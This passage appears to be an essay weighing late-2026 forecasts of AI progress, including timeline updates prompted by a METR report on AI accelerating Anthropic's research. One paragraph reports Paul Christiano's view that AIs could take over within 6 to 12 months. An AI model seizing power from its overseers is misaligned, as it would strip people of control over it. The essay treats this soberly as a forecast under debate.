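In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. The method extrapolates only the speed that AI adds. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and then, six months later, twice as fast, the added speed has doubled from 0.5 to 1. At that rate, programmers would be three times as fast after another six months and five times as fast six months after that. The method doesn't require estimating the time horizon an automated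 coder would need, but it does require estimates of productivity, and METR's first trial showed how badly people can misjudge productivity.

METR's report on Anthropic prompted a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

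They calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In July the same group had found measurable progress behind the scenario. The July finding compared many published metrics with the scenario, whereas the new one compares only the estimated contribution of AI to research at one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that estimate.

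Other forecasters were surprised too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his blog, thezvi, that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less impressed and asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the normal expectation.

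Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave the most alarming forecast. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Christiano, speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. According to Zvi, he thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. But Christiano has also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 he gave AI an 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. This makes it harder to dismiss him as a habitual alarmist, but it doesn't show that his new forecast is right.

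Mother Jones describes the idea of a government being overthrown by May as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such dangers within a few years rather than a few months. It quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Naam argues that forecasters had to build models when they lacked data from real workplaces, but should now use records from OpenAI and Google instead.

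Many forecasters changed their minds at once, but most were responding to the same report, so their agreement adds little to METR's findings. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, the forecasters' predictions are probably wrong in the same direction. Some of them also know one another well. Cotra, who wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, works at METR and is married to Christiano. The argument still depends on what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue.

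Several of these forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Mowshowitz expects later dates if companies or governments limit the pace. AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. If governments impose a long pause in early 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears that year, nobody will be able to tell whether the AI Futures Project's forecast would have come true without the pause.

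Of the forecasts still pending, Anthropic's has the earliest date. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and that this AI would at least match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the forecast more specifically and expressed scepticism about the date. As of November 2026, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training Anthropic's models on its own, so Anthropic would need very rapid progress over the winter for its forecast to be right.
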